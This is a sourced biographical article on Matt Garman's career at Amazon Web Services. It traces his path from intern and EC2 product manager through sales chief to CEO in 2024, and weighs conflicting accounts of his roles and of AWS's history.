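# Matt Garman's career: from EC2 product manager to chief executive of Amazon Web Services

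## Education, start-ups and the 2005 internship

Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. AWS had sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, Eadicicco reported for CNN in the spring of 2026 (*Amazon's big bet in AI has been 20 years in the making*). Garman has worked at AWS since he finished business school. He became chief executive on June 3, 2024, according to Channel Futures (*5 Things to Know About Incoming AWS CEO Matt Garman*, 2024), and still held the post on December 1, 2026, when Furrier published *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*.

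The Amazon job titles below come from The Org's *Matt Garman*, a page on a site that publishes companies' organisation charts. Most of the dates come from Del Rey (2024), a Fortune profile titled *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO*.

- **About 1999 to 2004:** product management at start-ups
- **Summer 2005:** intern at Amazon, in the group that became the cloud business
- **2006:** product manager at AWS, his first full-time job at Amazon
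- **2006 to 2020:** a series of posts at EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, and then vice president of AWS compute services
- **2020 to 2024:** head of AWS sales and marketing
- **Since June 3, 2024:** chief executive of AWS

### Cloud computing, and AWS in 2005

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet instead of owning the machines. Before that, a company that wanted to run a busy website had to buy servers, house them in a building with enough power and cooling, and hire people to maintain them. It also had to guess months ahead how many visitors would come, and machines stood idle if it guessed too high, while the site went down if it guessed too low. A cloud company buys the machines itself and rents them in small pieces to many customers at once. Because those customers are rarely all busy at the same hour, they can share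 fewer machines than they would need if each kept its own reserve. In Digitpatrox's *Why CEO Matt Garman is willing to bet AWS on AI*, a transcript of his interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Garman attributes this to the law of large numbers, since no single customer's surge overwhelms the whole.

GeekWire's *AWS at 20*, a history from March 2026, gives the early prices as 10 cents an hour for a server and 15 cents a month for each gigabyte of storage. At that rate, a customer could rent a hundred servers for ten hours for $100 and pay nothing more for them once the job ended. GeekWire describes an engineer at The New York Times who wanted to make the paper's scanned archive searchable. The company said this would cost too much by the usual means. The engineer did it over a weekend on rented servers, paying a couple of hundred dollars with a personal credit card, including the cost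 of a second run after the first went wrong.

In the summer of 2005, Amazon was a retailer, and its cloud business was a small group with neither S3, its storage service, nor EC2 on sale yet. S3 opened in March 2006 and EC2 in August. Rahul Singh, one of the group's first engineers, remembers Andy Jassy, the vice president in charge, repeatedly telling all-hands meetings of four or five people that AWS, which then had no revenue, could be a billion-dollar business.

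AWS's *Our Origins* says the company started the venture because running Amazon.com had taught it how hard and expensive computing infrastructure was to manage. Jassy gave a more specific account at Harvard Business School in 2013, according to GeekWire. In mid-2003 he was technical adviser to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and had to find out why software projects were taking so long. He found that engineers were spending months building storage, databases and computing capacity from scratch. At a meeting of six or seven people that summer, someone observed that other companies probably had the same trouble. Some former employees told GeekWire that Amazon has simplified its origin stories to centre on its current leaders, which is a reason to be careful with any account of these years, including those about Garman.

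Amazon announced "Amazon.com Web Services" in a press release in July 2002, so the name was already public when Garman interned there in 2005, though accounts of his internship usually describe the project as nameless. The name originally referred to a service that gave outside developers access to Amazon's product catalogue, so that their own sites could display and link to its goods. Tens of thousands of developers signed up within months. Amazon also opened a test version of a message-queuing service in 2004. Its plan to rent out storage and servers was still secret in 2005.

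### Stanford, the start-ups and Kellogg

Garman earned bachelor's and master's degrees in industrial engineering at Stanford University. Students in the field learn to design and improve systems of work, such as factories, hospitals and delivery networks. This includes forecasting demand, calculating how long queues will grow, and deciding how much stock or spare capacity is worth paying for.

In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* (June 2026), Garman called many parts of AWS "an operations problem" and compared its planning of land, power and servers to Amazon's handling of inventory and delivery trucks. When he explains why he joined, however, he talks about start-ups and new businesses and does not mention his degree.

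Garman spent the five years after Stanford at start-ups. Del Rey describes his work as product management, which means deciding what a product should do, what it costs and how to present it to customers, but does not name the employers. The Org lists two: Riffage, an online music company, where Garman was a product manager, and SideStep, a travel search company, where he was director of product management. That page is the only source for the names, and it gives no dates. The more senior title at SideStep suggests that Riffage came first. Josh McFarland, a friend from Stanford who later became a venture capitalist, told Del Rey that he worked briefly with Garman at an unnamed dot-com start-up. The dates in the list above are also estimates. Garman finished a two-year business degree in 2006, so he began it in 2004, which puts the start of the five years in 1999, near the height of the dot-com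 boom.

The business degree was an MBA from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management in Illinois. According to Kellogg's account of a September 2025 alumni event, Garman said the school had taught him to work across functions and "connect the dots", which he valued more than knowing how to write a business plan. He also recommended the two years as a time to reset and think about the next step in a career. His own next step came halfway through the degree. Full-time MBA students in the United States usually spend the summer between their two years as interns, and many employers use the internships to decide whom to hire.

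### Jassy's pitch

In a profile that Amazon published in 2024, shortly after naming him chief executive of AWS, Garman recalled that the company had invited its incoming interns to Seattle for a weekend to choose among projects. Managers described jobs in books, music and sporting goods in detail, and the other interns were excited by these retail jobs, but Jassy could say almost nothing about his project. Garman remembers him saying, "I can't tell you much about it, but it's heavy on technology," and assuring them that the new business had a lot of potential.

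Garman says he knew at once that he wanted Jassy's project. He explains that he had already worked at small companies and wanted to see how a large one invents things and starts new businesses, and Jassy's was the only project on offer that was openly a new business. He also found the idea interesting both as technology and as commerce. At the Kellogg event he said that he had start-up experience and loved the idea. It is a little unclear what he loved about it, since by his own account Jassy had told him almost nothing. The secrecy may have appealed to him, or "heavy on technology" may have been enough to interest an engineer who had been listening to people talk about sporting goods.

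These accounts agree, but they all come from Garman himself, speaking about twenty years later as head of the business he chose. The reasons he gives may well be true, though they are also the ones anyone would prefer to remember. He told the Kellogg audience that he had planned to stay three or four years, which suggests he did not foresee what was coming.

According to the Kellogg write-up, Jassy was a marketing executive at the time of the pitch. But Singh's memory of those staff meetings makes it more likely that Jassy was already running AWS and recruiting for his own group.

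### The intern's strategy paper

Eadicicco goes further and claims that Garman, as an intern that summer, "wrote the paper defining" the business strategy of AWS. Eadicicco's report does not give the paper's title, date or contents, or quote Garman or anyone else about it. Garman may be the source, since Eadicicco interviewed him at Amazon's headquarters in mid-March 2026. He does not mention the paper when he describes the internship in the Amazon profile.

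It is plausible that he wrote a paper, because Amazon's managers presented proposals to one another in prose memos of up to six pages, and an intern with an idea would have had to write one. There is also some evidence that senior people paid attention to his work. Briefly's *Amazon's culture isn't for everyone*, a summary of a Fast Company interview, quotes Garman as saying that he presented to Bezos in a couple of meetings as an intern, and that Bezos cared about the ideas and not the rank of the person who had them.

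"Defining" is the difficulty, because by the summer of 2005 other people had already decided a good deal:

- In 2003 two Amazon engineers, Benjamin Black and Chris Pinkham, wrote a short paper proposing standardised, automated infrastructure for the company.
- In September 2003 Jassy wrote his own six-page plan for AWS.
- By January 2004 Bezos had approved the planning document for S3. Singh's manager handed him a copy on his first day and told him to build it.
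- Later in 2004 Pinkham moved to South Africa, where his team began work on what became EC2.

The basic commercial idea seems to be just as old. AWS would break computing into its simplest parts, sell each part separately, and charge customers only for what they used. Dave Schappell, an early head of product at AWS, recalls Bezos getting the idea of simple parts after reading "47 of our six-pagers", a number that is presumably a joke. Schappell left in 2004, so this was before Garman's internship. A paper from the summer of 2005 therefore came too late to determine whether Amazon would enter the business, what it would sell first, or the principle on which it would charge.

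Garman's internship work could still have mattered, because Amazon was planning the public launch during 2005 and working out which services to offer together. Jassy said in Xconomy's *Out of Bezos's Shadow* (2013) that AWS had dissenters inside the company even after it was approved. A good business case, with an estimate of who would buy and at what price, would have been useful to him. Garman was still drawing up pricing plans and running meetings about product names when he returned full-time in 2006, so some of the commercial detail was unfinished.

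Any strategy written down in 2005 left open who AWS's customers would be and how much money they would bring in. Around 2008, Jassy took John Rossman, a former Amazon executive, out for coffee to ask whether big companies would ever want to rent computing on demand. Rossman was doubtful. In 2013, Jassy was still describing AWS as a "high-volume, low-margin business". Two years later, Amazon published AWS's results for the first time, and they showed an operating margin of about 17%, compared with the 2% or 3% usual in retail.

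Comparing Garman's paper with Jassy's 2003 six-pager would show how much of Garman's was new, but that looks unlikely to happen because Amazon could not find the six-pager when GeekWire asked for it. Garman probably wrote a strategy paper for a business that Bezos and Jassy had already started, and CNN's wording probably overstates the paper's role by presenting it as the founding document.

### The joining date

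Garman was an intern at Amazon in the summer of 2005 and has been an employee since 2006. Sources disagree about when he joined because some count the internship and others don't. AWS gives 2005 on one of its pages. The Org dates his employment from August 2006, and Del Rey places the full-time job after his graduation that year. Garman seems to count from 2006. In the Decoder interview, recorded in December 2024, he said he had been at AWS for 18 years, while the host said 20 in the introduction.

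Garman was in his second year at Kellogg, and not yet on Amazon's permanent staff, when the company announced S3 on March 14, 2006, the date it gives for the public launch of AWS. The AWS page describes him as part of the early team that launched the business. That is fair if it refers to his work as an intern, or to EC2, which opened in the month The Org lists as his full-time start.

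## Product manager and head of compute, 2006 to 2020

When Garman returned to Amazon as an employee in August 2006, AWS had three salespeople worldwide and EC2 was just opening. He worked as a product manager for the next few years, then ran EC2, and eventually ran all of AWS's compute services, which rent out processing power. He left the compute business in January 2020.

### Was he the first product manager?

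Garman was probably not the first product manager of AWS, though writers often call him that, including Del Rey, and so does AWS on the web page for a video about his career. In the Decoder interview, Garman first said he was "the product manager for all of AWS", then said he was kidding and that there had been a couple of others. Dave Schappell had also been a head of product there earlier, when AWS mostly meant the catalogue service.

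Jassy was more careful in May 2024, when he, Adam Selipsky and Garman sent staff messages announcing that Garman would replace Selipsky as chief executive. Jassy called Garman "one of the first AWS product managers", and AWS used nearly the same words on an author page it wrote while Garman was running sales. This version is more credible because it agrees with Garman's own account, and because Jassy, who ran AWS in 2006 and was writing to praise Garman, had good reason to call him "the first" if that was true.

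Jassy also wrote that Garman, after a period working across all of AWS, became "our first product manager for EC2". But Willem van Biljon, who helped build EC2, seems to have done that work earlier. He led its product management and commercial strategy before leaving Amazon in July 2006, according to the LinkedIn profile quoted in *Amazon EC2 creators to start cloud computing biz* (Brodkin, 2010). Garman started the following month. Jassy may have meant that Garman was the first person with the title, or the first after EC2 opened to customers, and either could be true.

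### EC2 before Garman arrived

Other people had conceived and built EC2 by then. Chris Pinkham, one of the two engineers behind the 2003 infrastructure paper, proposed the service, then assembled and led the team in Cape Town, according to Quartz's *The South African origins of Andy Jassy's Amazon Web Services*. Dave Brown, who began working on EC2 in 2007 and later ran it, told The Next Platform (2021) that the entire team had been fourteen people and that its first "rack" of servers was a stack of laptops.

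Peter DeSantis came from Seattle to join them. In Amazon's *Firing up cloud machines like elves on roller skates*, the engineer Marc Brooker remembers meeting him in a Cape Town bar in 2006. Brooker was then a doctoral student who had spent six months, and much of his remaining funding, building one powerful computer to simulate radar. DeSantis told him anybody with a credit card would be able to rent a server. Brooker joined the team about six months later.

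EC2 was very basic when it opened in August 2006. It used a program called a hypervisor, in this case Xen, to divide each physical machine into virtual servers that each behaved like a whole computer to the person using it. Jeff Barr's launch announcement, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, offered a single type of virtual server, or instance, with 1.75 GB of memory, 160 GB of disk and roughly the power of a 1.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Customers could run up to 20 instances at once without special permission. All instances were in northern Virginia, and anything stored on an instance's disk disappeared when the instance shut down. Barr later wrote, in AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2*, that one could easily argue that any of the missing features was essential, yet customers started using the service right away.

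At 10 cents an hour, a server that ran all year cost $876, but the attraction was that customers could rent one for only the hours they needed. One early user, Daniel Drucker, wanted to analyse brain scans on 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks, and 20 machines for two hours cost $4.

Animoto, a start-up that made videos out of people's photographs, is a larger example of the same thing. In early 2008 it went from fewer than 100 instances to 3,400 in a week. At the launch price of 10 cents an hour per instance, its bill would have risen from less than $10 an hour to $340 an hour, or $8,160 a day. If the number rose steadily, Animoto averaged about 1,750 instances and owed roughly $29,400 for the week. The real bill may have been higher, because AWS was renting out larger servers by then. Without EC2, Animoto would have had to buy and install about 3,300 machines in seven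 days, and would still have owned them after the rush.

The team had probably settled on hourly pricing, and perhaps the 10 cents, before Garman started, since van Biljon was responsible for commercial strategy. But Barr recalls that AWS was still finalising the pricing model and "innumerable other details" shortly before the launch, so Garman could have been there for the end of that work.

### What he did as a product manager

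Jassy credits Garman with helping to create AWS's first service level agreements, defining new features and creating new pricing plans. In Amazon's 2024 profile, Garman says he also worked on the pages that describe each product to customers. Jassy names no pricing plan, and the only feature he names is EBS, the disk service that opened in 2008. The word "helping" suggests that Garman shared much of the credit with others.

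Garman told Decoder that his main frustration in 2006 was having too little capacity to deliver the huge list of things customers needed, so much of the job was deciding what to do first. He also had to explain why a bookseller should run anyone's computers, and to introduce a different way of building software. He told Platformer that companies were used to taking very good care of a couple of servers, and AWS was asking them to treat servers as disposable.

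Garman told Decoder's host that in 2007 and 2008, when the company was learning how to scale, he worried more often about whether something on the internet was running properly on AWS. Brown describes one of the problems. The makers of networking equipment expected data centre staff to change its settings by hand, perhaps once a week or once a month. By early 2008, EC2 had to change them every few seconds, sometimes whenever a customer started an instance.

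### The first service level agreements

In a service level agreement, a cloud provider publishes the minimum reliability that customers can expect and promises to compensate them if it falls short. Barr explained in AWS's *Amazon S3 At Your Service* (2007) that this minimum is usually somewhat lower than what the engineers expect the system to deliver.

That post announced the agreement for S3, which took effect on October 1, 2007. AWS promised 99.9% uptime each month, so in a 30-day month S3 could be down for about 43 minutes before AWS owed anything. Below 99.9%, a customer could claim a credit worth 10% of the month's S3 charges. The credit rose to 25% if uptime fell below 99%, which is a little over seven hours of downtime. This is the agreement Garman is most likely to have worked on, if Jassy is right that Garman did that work before specialising in EC2.

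EC2 had no service level agreement until it left beta in October 2008. Amazon (2008) then promised 99.95% availability, measured over the previous 365 days, which allowed for about 4 hours and 23 minutes of downtime a year.

The availability promise was narrower than it sounds. AWS divides each region into availability zones, isolated locations meant to fail independently. According to AWS's *Big Day for Amazon EC2*, a region counted as unavailable only when more than one of its zones had lost its connection to the outside world. A customer's server could fail, or a whole zone could go offline, without AWS breaching the agreement. The agreement therefore mainly benefited customers who spread their servers over several zones.

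AWS tightened EC2's uptime guarantee while Garman was vice president of EC2. AWS's *Prior Version(s) of Amazon EC2 Service Level Agreement* (2018) includes a June 2013 agreement that promises 99.95% uptime each month, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime. The percentage is the same as in 2008, but it was then measured over a year, so a single three-hour failure that would have been within the old limit would break the new one. The November 2017 version promises 99.99%, which allows a little over four minutes of downtime a month. The compensation stayed modest. A customer with a $1,000 monthly bill would get $100 off a future bill for a two-hour failure, regardless of how much the customer lost in sales.

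### EBS, his first service

The vanishing disks were a serious limitation for customers such as online shops, whose databases change with every order and must survive when a machine breaks. They did not matter much for a server that only sent out web pages, since a replacement could start from the same stored copy of its software.

S3 could not easily replace a disk. It stores each item under a name and returns it on request, which suits photographs and backups, but a database constantly reads and rewrites small parts of large files. Barr acknowledged in AWS's *Storage Space, The Final Frontier*, an April 2008 preview of EBS, that programs could not readily use S3 as a file system. Network Computing's *Amazon Cloud Adds Persistent Storage Feature* (2008) reported that some customers built their own ways of saving data from an instance to S3. Customers who copied their data every hour could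 still lose up to an hour of it.

EBS, short for Elastic Block Store, opened in August 2008 and separated the disk from the server:

1. The customer creates a volume, which at first could be anything from 1 GB to 1 TB. AWS automatically keeps duplicate copies of it within one availability zone.
2. The customer attaches the volume to an instance. To the instance it looks like a blank hard disk, so the customer can format it and put an ordinary database on it.
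3. If the instance fails, the customer attaches the same volume to another instance in that zone, and the saved data is still there.
4. The customer can also save a snapshot of the volume to S3, and use it as a backup or to create a new volume in a different zone.

AWS's *Amazon EBS (Elastic Block Store)* listed prices of 10 cents a month per gigabyte and 10 cents per million requests to read or write data. A 100 GB database that made 50 million requests in a month would have cost $15, plus server rental.

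Jassy wrote that Garman "led the team that defined, launched, and operated EBS", and Garman calls it the first service he built and led. The publicity from the time does not mention him, and Amazon's press release for the launch instead quotes DeSantis, the general manager of EC2. The omission is weak evidence against their accounts, since Amazon was presenting EBS as a feature of EC2 and would naturally have quoted the more senior person. The need for something like EBS was clear before anyone defined the product. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in All Things Distributed's *Amazon EBS* (2008) that the company had studied how its own programs used storage before designing any of these services, and had identified block storage, the kind EBS provides, as one of three main patterns. Garman's achievement was probably working out what the product should be and getting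 it to run reliably.

He says he was struck by how much detail other people at Amazon expected him to know. He had to know the operating figures, the latency (the delay before the disk responds) and where performance was improving, and be able to explain what customers wanted fixed and exactly how the team would fix it. He also says customers' feedback changed the team's plans, and that he still draws on the experience.

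### General manager of compute

At Amazon, a general manager is responsible for a whole service, including its engineering, operations and finances. A product manager may decide that customers need a faster disk, but the general manager also has to find engineers to build it, keep the existing disks working and make the business profitable. Garman eventually held this job for all of AWS's compute services.

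The firmest dates for Garman's senior compute roles are in Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon lists him as vice president of EC2 from December 2012 to September 2018 and vice president of AWS Compute Services from then until January 2020, a total of seven years and one month.

On the author page, however, AWS credits him with "over 10 years" as vice president of EC2 and compute. That figure most likely includes an earlier job. DeSantis was still general manager of EC2 in October 2008, but Lev8 Media's directory of executives, which is not a strong source, lists Garman as director and general manager of EC2 from 2009 to 2012. If the directory is right, Garman ran EC2 or compute for more than ten years and was a vice president for about seven of them.

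Jassy says Garman became general manager of all compute services in 2016, two years before his title changed in the 10-K. Garman may have taken on the wider job first and received the title later, or Jassy may have misremembered. Garman was already running EC2 by 2015, when eWeek quoted him as vice president of EC2 on the faster networking in M4, a new family of instances.

A smaller discrepancy concerns storage. AWS's author page and Amazon's current biography of Garman include all storage services among his responsibilities, while Jassy and the 10-K mention only compute. Responsibility for EBS would explain part of the storage claim, but not the inclusion of S3.

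### Per-second billing, Nitro and Graviton

In 2017, during Garman's last years at EC2, AWS began charging for instances by the second instead of by the hour. Under hourly billing, a customer who needed 100 servers for ten minutes paid for 100 hours. At the 2006 price, that job cost $10, compared with $1.67 when billed by the second. The change helps customers whose work comes in short bursts, and it removes the temptation to keep a server running because the hour is already paid for.

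The Nitro system, also from 2017, changed how EC2 shares a physical machine among customers. Originally, the hypervisor and the networking and storage software ran on the same processor as customers' programs. They used up some of its capacity and caused uneven network delays, which customers were complaining about by 2008 or 2009. Brown says AWS spent about a decade moving this work, one function at a time, onto separate hardware with its own chips. Customers could then use the whole main processor, with performance close to that of a machine they had to themselves.

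Graviton, introduced in 2018, is a main processor that Amazon designed itself, using technology from the British company Arm. Until then AWS had depended on Intel and AMD. Brown told The Next Platform that new generations of their chips brought improvements of only about 15%, while Amazon's design gave customers 40% more performance for their money. AWS aimed the early Graviton instances at customers who spread simple, low-cost work over many servers.

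All three came out under Garman's management. There is slightly more evidence about his role in Nitro, because he says he has led hypervisor teams, though he does not name Nitro or say when he led them. Work on Nitro began around 2008, when DeSantis was general manager of EC2 and Garman was working on its disks.

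## Head of sales, and the successions of 2021 and 2024

In January 2020 Jassy moved Garman from building AWS's products to leading worldwide sales, marketing, technical support and professional services, whose consultants help customers move their systems to AWS. CRN's *AWS Taps Matt Garman For Top Sales And Marketing Role* likened the duties to those of a chief operating officer. The post had been vacant since Adam Selipsky left in 2016 to run Tableau, a Seattle data-analysis software company.

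The sales job was a promotion for Garman, who now reported to Jassy. A month earlier, he had joined the S-team, the 22 senior executives who advised Bezos on Amazon's direction. According to the South China Morning Post's *Amazon names Matt Garman new cloud unit sales chief*, the heads of marketing, government sales and business sales would report to him. Dave Brown took over compute.

Jassy did not explain the move when he recounted it in 2024, but he cited Garman's experience in both products and sales as a qualification for chief executive. He may have wanted Garman to get that experience.

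### From 5,000 people to 50,000

Unlike a product team, which works on one service, a sales team tries to interest each customer in all of them. When Garman ran compute, he could have his engineers change the product in response to a complaint. As head of sales, he had to pass the complaint to another executive's engineers, and his staff had to sell the product as it was in the meantime.

"I went from leading 5,000 to 50,000 people," Garman told alumni at the Kellogg School of Management event. He said motivating salespeople was very different from motivating engineers, and that he had to start from scratch.

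It is not clear that he had 50,000 people at the beginning. The Information put the group at more than 60,000 in late 2023, which would mean it had grown by only about a fifth in four years. AWS's annual sales roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023, and Selipsky has said that AWS was hiring quickly during the pandemic. Garman may have been thinking of the size the group reached later. (AWSInsider (2024) gives about 60,000 as the headcount of all of AWS, but The Information's figure is for the sales group alone.)

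Few accounts describe Garman at work in this period. Teresa Carlson, who ran government sales, told GeekWire about a meeting at which three AWS executives were trying to solve a problem for a technology leader at the CIA. Garman went to the whiteboard and began working out the details, and Carlson says he solved it. She does not date the meeting, so it could have happened during his years in compute. The evidence is better for two larger efforts, helping customers reduce their bills and reorganising the sales group.

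### Helping customers spend less

AWS's sales grew by more than 30% a year in 2021 and early 2022. Then the economy became uncertain and many customers looked for ways to save money. Garman's sales and support teams were spending much of their time helping them do so, Jassy wrote in his April 2023 letter to shareholders, quoted by CIO Dive.

Jassy's letter of the following year, published by Amazon, names three of the methods:

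- **Graviton processors:** at the 40% advantage Amazon claims for them, a job that cost $1,000 a month on other processors would cost about $714, so AWS would collect $286 less.
- **S3 Intelligent-Tiering:** this service finds stored data that the customer seldom uses and moves it to cheaper storage.
- **Savings Plans:** customers get lower prices if they commit to AWS for longer. AWS gives up some revenue now in return for more certain revenue later.

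The policy soon slowed AWS's growth. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said that AWS's growth rate in April 2023 was about five percentage points lower than in the first quarter, according to CRN's *AWS Key To Customer Optimization*. By the third quarter, growth had fallen to 12%. Customers would have cut some of their spending without help, so the policy accounts for only part of the slowdown.

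Writing to staff in May 2024, Jassy credited Selipsky with the policy, saying that the team made "the right long-term decision" under Selipsky's direction. He did not mention the policy in his praise of Garman, who managed the people who carried it out and may well have helped to shape it.

Jassy also wrote that by the end of 2023 customers were renewing for longer periods and committing to spend more. AWS's growth recovered to 17% in early 2024, which fits his argument that the policy would benefit AWS. But growth also sped up at Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses over the same months, so AWS might have recovered without the policy.

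### Reorganising the sales group

In November 2023 Garman told his staff in a memo, which GeekWire published in full, that he would reorganise the group from January 1, 2024. He wrote that customers valued AWS's expertise but wanted its staff to understand their industries and countries better. Teams serving large customers would specialise by industry where there was enough business to justify it. More technical experts would work close to customers, and local managers would make more of the decisions.

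A few weeks later, The Information gave a less flattering account, reporting that teams had developed conflicting sales strategies and that some customers were unhappy with how AWS assigned technical staff to help them. An AWS spokesperson told SiliconANGLE that the report described the reorganisation Garman had already announced. The two accounts are compatible, since Garman had said he wanted to "reduce complexity and inconsistency", so presumably the group had some of both. He had run it for almost four years by then and probably bears some responsibility for the problems, although the group's rapid growth must have made them harder to avoid.

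In April 2024 AWS cut several hundred jobs, roughly 1% of the group. Most were in sales operations and in training and certification. GeekWire reported that AWS was moving towards online courses and outside trainers. Garman told staff that the cuts would reduce duplication. In late May he wrote that the wider reorganisation had made "great progress", but gave no figures.

### Selipsky's return in 2021

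The top job at AWS opened a year after Garman moved to sales, when Bezos chose Jassy to succeed him as chief executive of Amazon. Many insiders expected Garman to get it, according to Del Rey. He had led large engineering teams as well as sales, and unlike Selipsky, he had never left AWS.

On March 23, 2021, Jassy told employees that he had chosen Selipsky. Some people were surprised, because Selipsky had been away for more than four years, but he too was a strong candidate. He had joined AWS in 2005 as one of its first vice presidents and ran sales, marketing and support for 11 years. *Amazon names new cloud unit chief after Jassy is promoted to CEO* (Day, 2021) described him as Jassy's right hand and noted that before he left, people had also seen him as a likely successor. Unlike Garman, he had also been a chief executive. At Tableau he had moved the business from permanent licences to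 subscriptions, and he had stayed in charge after Salesforce bought the company in 2019.

Selipsky returned on May 17 and replaced Jassy on July 5, according to CRN's *Longtime AWS Vet Charlie Bell Departing Amid Leadership Changes*. Garman then worked for Selipsky, who had previously held Garman's job and says he hired him in 2006. Del Rey writes that if Garman resented this, he did not show it. Garman stayed in sales for three more years, which he later called "a huge opportunity" to get to know customers and learn how sales teams operate.

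### Did Selipsky agree to leave after a few years?

Jassy's two accounts of the appointment differ. In the 2021 email, he praised Selipsky's judgment, team building and experience as a chief executive. He did not mention a limited term or say that Selipsky would prepare a successor.

In May 2024 Jassy told employees that in 2021 AWS had several leaders who could eventually run the business but would benefit from a few more years under "a more seasoned CEO". He wrote that he and Selipsky had agreed that Selipsky would "likely do it for a few years" and help prepare the next generation of leaders.

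The silence in 2021 is weak evidence against this, because a company has good reason not to introduce a new chief executive as temporary. Staff and customers would start focusing on his successor. Selipsky also supports part of Jassy's account. In his final days as chief executive, he told GeekWire that preparing the leadership team, including Garman, had been part of his mission, and that he and Jassy had discussed it early on.

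He was vaguer about the limited term. He said he had suspected he would want one more leadership job outside Amazon. In his farewell message he wrote that the idea of another chapter "at some point" had been in the back of his head, which does not suggest an agreed departure date. GeekWire reported that he had seemed to many people to have longer-term aspirations in the role.

The two men probably discussed succession in 2021 and left the timing open. Selipsky could have accepted that he would "likely" stay a few years and later hoped to stay longer. This does not establish whether he or Jassy decided that he should go in May 2024. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, suggested that the departure was part of "a price to pay" for AWS's slow start in AI, according to GeekWire. Luria was interpreting events from outside the company, and both Jassy and Selipsky describe a planned succession.

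### The handover of 2024

Amazon announced on May 14, 2024, that Garman would succeed Selipsky as chief executive of AWS, and he took over on June 3. Jassy said the change followed a plan he had made with Selipsky. Selipsky wrote that the time was right given the state of the business and its leadership team, and that he wanted to spend time with his family, rest and think about what to do next. Garman gave no reason for the change. He thanked Selipsky, said he wanted AWS to move faster and invent more, and warned of "organizational adjustments".

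Garman announced the changes about two weeks later. He would not directly replace himself as head of sales. The leaders of the sales, partner, services, industry and marketing groups would continue to report to him, and so would the heads of engineering and infrastructure. Garman said this would keep AWS closer to its customers. He also kept direct control of the organisation he had just reorganised.

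The timing surprised people because Selipsky had been in the job for only three years and growth was picking up again. The choice of Garman surprised few people, since he had been a leading candidate in 2021 and had gained three more years of experience. But ITPro's *Sluggish growth and blindsided by generative AI* called the departure predictable, and a TechCrunch interviewer, quoted in OODA Loop's *Enterprise AWS CEO Matt Garman on generative AI*, thought the choice of Garman was perhaps as surprising as the departure.

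### The business he took over

Amazon (2024) reported these results for AWS in the first quarter of that year:

- **Sales:** $25.0 billion, up 17% from a year earlier. Multiplying by four gives the run rate of $100 billion. Actual sales for the whole of 2023 were $91 billion.
- **Operating profit:** $9.4 billion, up from $5.1 billion. This was 61% of Amazon's total, although AWS brought in only 17% of its sales.

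AWS's operating profit was almost 38% of sales. Its annual sales run rate had been $54 billion when Selipsky returned in 2021.

Microsoft and Google were growing faster than AWS, however. Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate* (2024) puts AWS's share of the worldwide cloud infrastructure market at 31%, against 25% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. The market as a whole grew by 21% over the year, and AWS by 17%. Because AWS was larger, it could grow more slowly and still add more revenue. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $3.6 billion, and Selipsky believed that no major competitor had added as much.

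### The case for an insider, and the doubts about AI

Supporters of the appointment mostly pointed to Garman's knowledge of the company. Jassy wrote that he knew AWS's customers and business "as well as anybody in the world". In TechTarget's *Matt Garman to replace Adam Selipsky as AWS CEO*, Gary Chen of the research firm IDC said that some executives lack Garman's experience in the field. Sanjay Poonen, who worked with Garman on major projects while at the software company VMware, thought he resembled Jassy but was closer to the engineering.

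This knowledge may have been especially valuable because AWS had lost much of it. Charlie Bell, who ran engineering and operations, left in 2021 after 23 years at Amazon, and other senior people left around the same time. Rob Strechay, an analyst who had worked at AWS, said in SiliconANGLE's *Longtime AWS executive Matt Garman to succeed Adam Selipsky as CEO* (2024) that Selipsky never built a team that could replace the one Jassy had led. Strechay thought Selipsky was strong on operations but weaker on inventing products, where Garman had spent 14 years.

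The main doubt was whether an insider could change AWS enough to catch up in generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Microsoft, its largest backer, was adding the technology to its software. Forrester's *With Selipsky Out, What’s Next For AWS?* ranked AWS third in generative AI among the big cloud companies. Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, considered Garman "fully capable" but not the sort of "transformational" executive a company hires to make major changes.

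Selipsky rejected the idea that AWS was unprepared. He said that Amazon had worked on generative AI for years, and that tens of thousands of customers were using Bedrock, the AWS service that gives them access to AI models from Amazon and other companies. That suggests wide interest, but not how much those customers spent. *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that company leaders expected several billion dollars of revenue from generative AI in 2024, still a small part of AWS's business. GeekWire found that Amazon Q, AWS's new AI assistant, had not yet caught on as Bedrock had.

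Garman could not break completely with the existing strategy, because he had helped present it. At an event in autumn 2023, he said AWS had started by asking customers what they would want from generative AI, before building it into its own applications. He said those conversations had led AWS to concentrate on security and data protection. This focus made sense for banks and governments, but it left Microsoft and Google to attract attention with products anyone could try.

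Forrester thought AWS now had to choose between following Microsoft into finished AI applications and continuing to sell the components customers use to build their own. AWS had good reason to keep selling components, since they had made it the market leader and many customers already kept their data there. But Microsoft might win over office workers by putting AI into programs they used every day. Garman had made his name with two of these components, EC2 and EBS, so he seemed likely to keep selling them.

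## Chief executive since June 2024

Garman chooses the executives who run AWS's services, decides which services to offer or close, and leads its dealings with customers and partners. Jassy, as chief executive of Amazon, sets the rules on office work for the whole company and presents its spending plans to investors. Since late 2025, the head of Amazon's AI models and chips has reported directly to Jassy.

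### Where Garman's authority ends

Jassy announced that last change in a memo to employees, which Amazon published without a date. The memo is probably from December 2025, because it mentions AI models "just launched at re:Invent", AWS's annual conference. Peter DeSantis, who ran EC2 when it opened, was by then leading AWS's computing, storage and database services and the team that designs its chips. Jassy put him in charge of a new organisation for Amazon's largest AI models, its chips and quantum computing. One reason he gave was the advantages of designing models, chips and cloud software together.

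Garman therefore sells chips whose designers do not report to him. Losing the models probably mattered less, since another executive, Rohit Prasad, had led their development, and Jassy had introduced the first Nova models himself in 2024. Garman kept the computing, storage and database services, and Jassy left it to him to announce how AWS would organise them.

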